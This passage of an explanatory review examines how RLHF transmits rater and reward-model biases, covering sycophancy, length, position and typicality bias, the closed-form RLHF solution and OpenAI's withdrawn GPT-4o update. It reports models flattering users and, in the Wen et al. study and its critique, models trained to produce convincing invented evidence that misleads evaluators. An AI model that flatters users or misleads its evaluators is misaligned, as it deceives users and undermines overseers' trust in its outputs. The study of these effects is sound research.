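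Much of this gap is harmless because it occurs when the user is right. On valid factual claims, it was over 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. How much raters reward agreement when the user is wrong therefore depends on the data set. The three data sets differ in their raters, instructions, questions and answers, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters most.

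Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model can learn a bias from sound labels. If the users in a data set are mostly right, raters have good reason to prefer answers that agree with the user, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove under what conditions a reward that favours agreement makes the trained model more sycophantic.

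### Why agreement between raters is a weak check

Developers often check labels by measuring how often raters agree. InstructGPT's contractors and the experts in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed on roughly 70% to 80% of comparisons, but agreement depends heavily on the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Hosking and colleagues found agreement of 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal, but 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. On a similar scale, Wu and Aji found agreement of 0.08 between crowdworkers and experts, and 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1.

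Low agreement between raters shows that their labels are noisy, but raters can also agree on wrong labels, for example because they all trust a confident tone. A developer who kept only the raters closest to the majority would strengthen any bias that the majority shares.

A shared bias could also come from working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long periods of distressing work may shift raters' preferences, for example towards answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and they are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer as a result. Across all labels, the comforting answer would then be chosen 3 percentage points more often on average, however many labels the developer collects.

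Those numbers are illustrative. The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and an audit method, but reports no data. Its planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3 to see whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, but it could not show that raters' distress caused any difference. The existing evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing answers. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preferences drift as they see more distressing material, but this requires records that are not public.

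### Training against raters' weak spots

Besides passing on raters' biases, RLHF can make raters less accurate by changing the errors they see, even if the raters themselves don't change. Suppose a rater catches 80% of careless errors but only 30% of well-argued ones. If a model's wrong answers are half of each kind, the rater catches 55% of them, but that falls to 30% if training leaves only the well-argued kind. Training shifts errors toward the well-argued kind whenever those earn more reward than careless ones.

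*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In the first task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

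The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a reward model that learned from Chatbot Arena votes or one that learned from human judgements of arguments about similar passages. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
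|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while the share that were correct barely changed. The false-positive rates in the middle column cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. The question-answering model already invented evidence before RLHF, which was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong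 answers misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. The training software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which they estimate left the model without the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received no passage. Because neither kind of model could identify the right answers, sounding convincing was nearly the only way to increase the reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

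They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Next, they kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as reward rose. They tested only this version and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model.

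Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since people often judge answers without being able to check everything. That is true of some rating work, but their paper did not mention the truncation, and a developer who noticed that a model could not read the questions would fix it. The results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They are better evidence that people approve more of a model's mistakes when training rewards answers that look right and gives the model no means of being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly this incentive affects models in standard RLHF.

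### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of the clearest cases from a deployed product involved ratings from users rather than hired raters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users complained that the new version was sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

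In a fuller account, OpenAI said that the update had combined a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, highlighted OpenAI's statement that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

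Before OpenAI released the update, testers had instructions to check the model's tone and style but not its sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had rated it well.

A user who gives a thumbs-up reacts to one answer in their own conversation, often without knowing whether it is accurate. A hired rater usually compares two answers to someone else's question, under written instructions. OpenAI's account suggests that the choice of feedback mattered, because user ratings rewarded flattery more than its existing signal did. But OpenAI introduced several changes together and said only that each may have contributed, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

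### How much better ratings help

Developers can test whether a program runs, but they need human raters to judge whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. Raters' labels are biased but still useful. In hh-rlhf, truthfulness made raters more likely to prefer an answer, and even the crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's study preferred correct answers to seriously wrong ones of the same length. Removing raters would remove their biases along with most of the evidence about what people want, so developers have reason to improve the ratings instead.

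Choosing better raters helps with obvious errors. When the two answers were the same length, experts preferred the correct answer to one with major errors 83% of the time, compared with 59% for crowdworkers. But when the correct answer was half as long as the other and the errors were minor, the experts did no better than chance. Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained, well-rewarded raters and carefully combining several opinions, though they did not test how much either would help.

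More time probably helps as well. Three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for each of Wen and colleagues' reading questions. Evaluators who had three minutes and a model arguing for one side were wrong on more than 40% of questions even before RLHF, compared with 50% for guessing. Time may not explain all of these errors, because the people who made the answer key did not have to read a model's arguments.

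Clearer instructions helped GPT-4 but not crowdworkers. Wu and Aji asked judges for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4's ratings implied that a short correct answer would beat a long one with several minor errors 72% of the time, up from 35% when it gave a single overall verdict. Crowdworkers asked only about accuracy still rated short answers with major errors almost level with short correct ones. A separate question about accuracy could help GPT-4, which had sometimes noticed an error and still preferred the longer answer, but not raters who had never noticed the error.

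Tools for checking answers have a similar limit, because raters have to know what to check. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators could run the code. They spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still made more mistakes. This was partly because the wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas before RLHF a wrong program had typically failed the first one.

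## What does the mathematics of preference training predict for a bias?

Even good raters leave some bias in their labels. In an idealised case, the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives a short rule that predicts how training changes any bias, given the bias's strength before training and how far the reward favours it.

### From the objective to a log-odds rule

For a prompt x and a possible answer y, the exact solution of the RLHF objective, average r(x,y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base), is

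π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x).

Here π is the model being trained, π_base is the starting model (usually an instruction-tuned one, despite the subscript), and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The proof takes two steps. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = (1/β) × [log(π*/π_base) + log Z]. Putting this into the objective, for any candidate π, leaves

(1/β) × log Z(x) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*).

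The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Z(x) sums over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b and taking logarithms gives

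new log-odds of a over b = old log-odds + β × (r(a) − r(b)).

The last term is the push that training gives to a over b. DPO rests on the same rule. Under the Bradley–Terry model the reward gap equals the log-odds that a rater prefers a, so the change in the model's log-odds, divided by β, should match the raters' log-odds. DPO trains the language model on that match directly. (Rafailov and colleagues use the inverse β.)

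The rule includes the old log-odds in full. They may reflect knowledge, chance features of the training text or a bias, and the KL penalty protects all three equally.

### A judge that favours the first answer

The judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time has an offset of 0.85 in log-odds. Its verdict is also text, so the rule applies to it, with "A" and "B" as the two answers. The push is β times the difference in reward between the two verdicts.

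| Reward for choosing the first answer | Push | New log-odds | Chance of choosing the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for the second (bias ignored) | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Lower (bias opposed) | −0.5 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Lower, by exactly enough | −0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| Lower, by too much | −1.5 | −0.65 | 34% |
| Higher (bias shared) | +0.5 | 1.35 | 79% |

A bias can therefore survive training that never rewards it. If both verdicts earn the same reward, training does not shift the model toward either one, whatever the value of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tasks with several correct answers. Two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, and weakening the KL penalty does not change this.

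A reward that opposes the bias may not remove it either. Suppose the reward for choosing the first answer is 0.1 points lower. With β = 5, the push is −0.5 and some bias remains. With β = 8.5 the bias disappears, and with β = 15 the judge favours the second answer. A judge with a different offset would need a different β.

Preference training might also improve a judge without changing the offset. If the reward is higher for picking the better answer in either position, training increases the quality gap q while the offset b stays at 0.85. The table starts with q at 0.4, as in the earlier example, and increases it.

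| Quality gap q | Better answer wins from first place | Better answer wins from second place | Verdict reverses when the answers swap | Picks the first of two equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 78% | 39% | 56% | 70% |
| 1.4 | 90% | 63% | 39% | 70% |
| 3.0 | 98% | 90% | 12% | 70% |

Reversals fall from 56% to 12%, but the judge still picks the first of two equal answers 70% of the time. Someone who measured only reversals would wrongly conclude that most of the position bias had gone. The difference is larger at temperature zero, where the verdict reverses only if q is smaller than b. The judge in the top row then reverses on every pair and the other two never do, although all three have the same offset. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to test pairs of equal quality or estimate q and b separately.

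### How raters' preference for agreement reaches the model

With sycophancy, the reward may share the bias, since raters in several data sets favour answers that match the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues work out what follows. They take a prompt that conveys a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Let g be 1 for an endorsing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Their first theorem is

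share endorsing after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when endorsing answers tend to have the larger weights e^(βr).

The same result can be written in a form closer to the log-odds rule. If m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over endorsing answers and m₀ is its average over correcting ones, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by m₁/m₀. For example, if β is 1 and every endorsing answer scores one point higher than every correcting one, the odds grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72. A model that starts by endorsing the false belief in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 4, ends at 40%, while a model that starts at 1% ends at only 2.7%. Reward for agreement therefore does the most harm on questions where the starting model's answers are already divided.

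For small β the condition is simpler. The weight e^(βr) is then close to 1 + βr, so the change in the share is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of endorsing answers − mean reward of correcting answers),

where p is the starting share. Only the difference in mean reward decides the direction.

The optimisation strength β can determine which way a bias moves, as well as how far, because rare high-scoring answers have more influence as β grows. Suppose endorsing answers always score 1, while correcting answers score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the tenth time, for a mean of 0.5. Endorsement has the higher mean, so weak training increases it. But training weights each answer by e^(βr), which grows so quickly with the score r that the few excellent corrections reduce endorsement below its starting level once β passes about 0.3. At β = 1, a model that started at 20% endorsement ends at about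 4%. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering answers can make a model sycophantic even if corrections score better on average.

The reward gap comes from the labels. Only pairs with one endorsing and one correcting answer can create it, because all other pairs compare two answers of the same kind. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average, over these mixed pairs, of the log-odds that a rater prefers the endorsing answer. If a Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the mean reward gap equals this average.

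Suppose raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time for every mixed pair, so that their odds of choosing it are 1.5 to 1 and the reward gap is 0.41. Training then multiplies the model's odds of endorsement by 1.5 to the power β. A model that endorsed 20% of the time before training will do so 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5. Raters who lean only slightly towards agreement can thus produce a model that agrees most of the time, even if training works as intended.

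The average is over log-odds, not wins, which matters when raters feel strongly about a few answers. Suppose the endorsing answer wins 60% of the time in 90% of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, perhaps because agreement there would be dangerous. Raters then choose endorsement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are −0.09, and the mean reward slightly favours correction. How often raters prefer agreement is therefore not enough to predict what the reward model learns.

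A single score may also fail to fit real preferences. Raters might prefer a to c and c to d by margins that are inconsistent with their choice between a and d. For this case, Shapira and colleagues prove the weaker result that the reward still favours endorsement if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs. They also construct an example with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour endorsement by 0.32, but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

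Raters may prefer a false answer because they find agreement kinder or because they hold the same false belief. If shared beliefs cause much of the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as ChatGPT users did with the thumbs-up ratings used in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

### What more labels can and can't change

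These theorems assume unlimited labels, so the bias they describe remains after the noise is gone. With 100 comparisons and a true 60% preference for agreement, the estimated reward gap has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the reward model might by luck be neutral about agreement. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to about 0.04, and the reward model will almost certainly favour agreement by close to 0.41.

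More data does help when it consists of examples of what the model should produce. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys, using ordinary next-token training. Before this training, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the models. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. They distinguish this kind of error, which comes from having too few examples, from a gap that the training objective creates, which persists however much preference data developers collect. Labels from biased raters are examples of biased judgments, so a model trained on more of them gets closer to those judgments.

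### The smallest correction

If the labels will stay biased, a developer can change the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Among all models that endorse a false belief no more often than the starting model does, they find the one closest, in KL divergence, to what unrestricted RLHF would have produced. Developers can reach it by running RLHF with a penalty of λ points on each answer that endorses a false belief, where

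λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)).

When every endorsing answer scores 0.41 points higher than every correcting one, λ is 0.41 and the penalty cancels the advantage. Within each group, the answers keep the relative probabilities RLHF would have given them, so training can still favour the clearer of two corrections. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and the penalty has no effect.

The penalty only returns sycophancy to its level before RLHF, so a model that endorsed false beliefs 20% of the time before RLHF still does so afterwards. Similarly, if a judge chose the first answer 70% of the time before RLHF, a penalty that only cancelled a push towards that answer would return the rate to 70%. Reaching 50% would take a further penalty of 0.85/β.

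The formula also gives a different λ for each prompt, which takes too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one penalty for all prompts. Both versions require reliably detecting when the model agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. People often imply a belief without stating it, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty, so it is unknown whether the minimal correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

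### How often rewards favour agreement

The theorems don't establish how common such reward gaps are. To find out, Shapira and colleagues used questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think so but aren't sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

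Endorsing answers had a higher mean reward than corrective ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged a reply. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, corrective answers had the higher mean reward, and the theory predicts that weak training reduces sycophancy there.

The scores may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user could have made the answers warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would then seem to reward agreement.

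They next tested whether the reward gap predicts how behaviour changes. They used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, with a larger N standing in for a larger β. The answers came from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This is partly expected, since choosing the highest-reward answer tends to select agreement when the reward model scores it higher. But the researchers had measured the gap on answers that another model was instructed to write, and it still predicted the changes in answers that Llama 3 wrote without such instructions.

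There is less evidence from actual training. The same Llama model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, than before it. The direction of the change agrees with the theory, but this is one pair of models, and the comparison did not vary the reward, so it does not show that the gap caused the change.

### Typicality bias

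Raters may also share a bias with the starting model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that people prefer familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research which found that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe what is easy to read. A base model learns to predict ordinary text, so they measure how typical an answer is by the probability the base model gives it.

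Their main test uses HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer that was more probable under the base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. An answer one standard deviation more probable had 1.42 times the odds of being rated more helpful with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model, and 1.47 times with GLM 4.5. The effect remained when they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness.

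In another test, five base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference data sets, where chance would be 50%. However, GPT-4 labelled one of these data sets and another had mixed sources, so the result does not reflect human preferences alone.

It is less clear that this preference is a bias. Raters favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, beyond what correctness explains, but some of those answers may be better because they are clearer, better organised or more relevant. The regression on matched pairs did not control for these qualities or for length.

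Whatever its cause, such a preference has a distinctive effect in the formula. Suppose the learned reward is

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α × log π_base(y|x),

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Substituting this into the solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β·r_true(x,y)).

The starting model's probabilities now have an exponent greater than 1. Among equally good answers, this acts like a lower temperature, making common answers more common and rare ones rarer. If αβ is 0.5 and the starting model generates one coffee joke three times as often as another equally good one, the trained model generates it 5.2 times as often. Zhang and colleagues propose this as an explanation for mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to produce nearly the same answer every time.

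How much sharpening their data imply is uncertain. They estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with the two base models, but used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the whole-answer figure is 200 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 in the formula. At β = 10, the exponent would then be 1.03 instead of 6.7. The direction of the effect would be the same, but the claim that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse depends on the effect's size. GX-Chen and colleagues show that ordinary differences in reward can also cause collapse. Equal steps in reward multiply the odds by equal factors, so with a weak KL penalty the highest-scoring answer gets nearly all the probability.

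When a judge's verdict is a single token, the two measures of probability are the same. If the reward favoured typical verdicts, training would multiply the judge's log-odds by 1 + αβ, including the part that comes from position. With αβ = 0.5, the position offset of 0.85 would become 1.28, and the judge would pick the first of two equal answers 78% of the time instead of 70%. This calculation is hypothetical, because nobody has shown that raters prefer typical verdicts.

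Finished models show extreme sharpening when choosing between equal options. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose uniformly among options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some tasks the leading option's log-odds exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. The paper traces this to instruction-following post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of preference labels.

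### From chat data to verdicts

All these predictions describe an ideal optimum that real training doesn't reach. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, whereas developers have limited data, network size and computing power. The result also depends on the KL penalty working as intended. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward by itself drives a model towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty only opposes this and needs careful tuning.

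The formula also treats every prompt separately, which is a more serious problem for a judge. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one kind of prompt changes its behaviour on others. This could reduce a bias that the formula would preserve. In the example with q = 0.4, removing the offset raises the judge's accuracy over both orders from 58% to 60%. Rewarding correct verdicts on many such pairs, in random order, would therefore create some pressure to shrink the offset everywhere. The gain is small, so this pressure might be weak.

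Ordinary chat data offers even less pressure of this kind. It consists mostly of users' requests and possible replies, and seldom asks raters to score a verdict on two answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, not on judging. Raters' labels in such data therefore provide little evidence about whether the verdict "A" or "B" deserves more reward, and the reward model's scores for such verdicts may depend on what it learned before preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favoured different words even after the same training on the same preference data.

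A bias could still reach the judge indirectly. If raters favour long answers, training makes long answers more probable under the model. If judges favour text to which they assign high probability, the trained model would also favour long answers when judging, even though it was never rewarded for doing so. However, the evidence that judges favour probable text is only correlational, and the size of this effect is unknown.

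Researchers can also use the log-odds rule in reverse, to infer a reward from how a model changed. Christian and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, researchers can treat any model as the result of training any other model on some reward, which they can recover from the difference in the two models' log-probabilities. For a judge, they can compare the log-odds of its verdicts before and after preference training. The difference is the push, whether it came from the labels, the reward model or shared weights. But because every possible outcome fits some reward, the formula can't predict the push on verdicts from chat labels alone, and researchers have to measure it.

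## Are the reward models that RLHF trains unbiased judges?

Reward models are biased judges. Features other than quality affect their scores, and some of these features affect reward models more than they affect people. Developers usually build a reward model from an instruction-tuned language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. The reward model can therefore pick up bias from what the language model learned from text, as well as from the labels.

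### Values from the base model

One-word answers show the base model's influence most clearly. In 2025, Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. The same developer had used the same preference data to build another on Meta's Llama, which scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across the ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how their rankings differed.

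To check that this does not depend on one wording, their 2026 study uses 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring the full vocabulary on every version would have taken too much computation, so the researchers scored words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. The first lists words for agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and for communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). All ten reward models ranked high on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Six were built on Llama and four on Gemma.

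When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the two families were not just giving certain words high scores whatever the question. The effect was medium-sized, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models and five and none for the Gemma models.

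The second dictionary covers moral words. When the question was about the best thing, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction when the question was about the worst thing, so they are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

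If these leanings come from the base models, the language models should show them before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns, and found the same pattern in the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. They also inverted the closed-form RLHF solution to calculate the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. In all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, this reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

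The ten published reward models also differ in training data and method, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, keeping the data and settings identical within each pair. They trained one pair on about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork data set. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. They trained other pairs on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a second data set, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the gap, and it took about 100,000 preferences to mostly close it.

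A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, favoured communion more strongly than Gemma, and its reward model still differed from the other two even after training on 106,000 preferences. A published family of reward models also shows a large gap between its Llama and Gemma versions after more than 630,000 preferences. Its developers used a training method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve the base model's leanings.

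The controlled runs are good evidence that the base model causes the difference, because nothing else varied. They show a bias in values, but they don't test whether a reward model favours longer answers or depends on the order of the options. "Greatest thing ever" has no correct answer, so neither family's preferred word is wrong. The scores are biased because they depend on which base model the developer chose, when they should depend only on the preferences in the data.

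### How a slight lean towards length grows

Length bias shows how a reward model can exaggerate a pattern in its labels. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three data sets and used each model for RLHF on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The data sets were WebGPT, which contains human comparisons of long answers; Stack, which uses votes on technical questions; and RLCD, which contains preferences generated by a language model.

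| Data set | Labels that favour the longer answer | Correlation of reward with length | Mean answer length before → after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after RLHF. On WebGPT, the two sets earned almost the same reward, so nearly all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Answers from the model trained this way beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. However, OpenAI models judged these comparisons, and they may themselves favour longer answers.

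The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but length was easy for the reward models to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs and found that the models' confidence stayed low on most of them. Where a model became confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, including in most of the cases where it was confidently wrong.

Picking the answer with the higher score then turns a slight preference into a consistent one. Suppose all a reward model learned from WebGPT was that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. The best-fitting reward gap is only 0.23 points, but a judge that picks the higher score will choose the longer answer every time. Setting an LLM judge's temperature to zero has the same effect on its offset.

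Balancing the data, so that longer answers won as often as shorter ones, gave mixed results. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing worked well only on Stack, where the correlation almost disappeared and RLHF with the balanced reward model produced shorter answers that won 57% of comparisons with answers from standard training.

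### Reward models compared with people

A correlation with length does not prove bias, because longer answers may contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting.

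Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict served as the standard. The researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs, which needed expertise in language processing. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork data and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

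The reward models came closest to people on lists, choosing the list version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. This is hardly a bias relative to human preference, but it may still be one relative to quality, in which case people share it. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs and people in about 50%, while the reward models chose it slightly less often than people.

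Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer was a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. An answer that was the only one in its pair to contain jargon was labelled better 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models amplify such imbalances.

This explanation works for lists and perhaps for jargon, but the paper's own counts don't support it for length. The preferred answer was the longer one in 44.6% of the training pairs and the shorter one in 51.6%, so the labels slightly favored shorter answers. Vague answers almost always lost to specific ones in the training data, yet the reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time. The rewriting may be partly responsible, because in the paper's example of this bias, the vague answer is a bulleted list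 of eight topics and the specific answer is in paragraphs. A reward model that is biased toward lists would choose the vague one.

They tried to reduce these biases by adding training pairs that penalise each feature. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, two features that the reward models had not favoured more than people did.

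This study shows that reward models can favour length and jargon when people given the same answers mostly don't. Those people did not provide the training labels, so the study does not directly compare reward models with the raters whose labels trained them.

### Reward for stated confidence

Reward models can also favour a feature that their labels hardly cover. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared copies of the same RewardBench answer that differed only in an added line stating a confidence between 0 and 10. Both a standard reward model and a DPO-trained model, which can serve as one, consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the benchmark marks the answer as the worse of its pair.

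Preference data rarely includes such confidence lines, so raters can't have taught this preference directly. It may have generalized from raters' preference for confident wording or come from the base model. Leng and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

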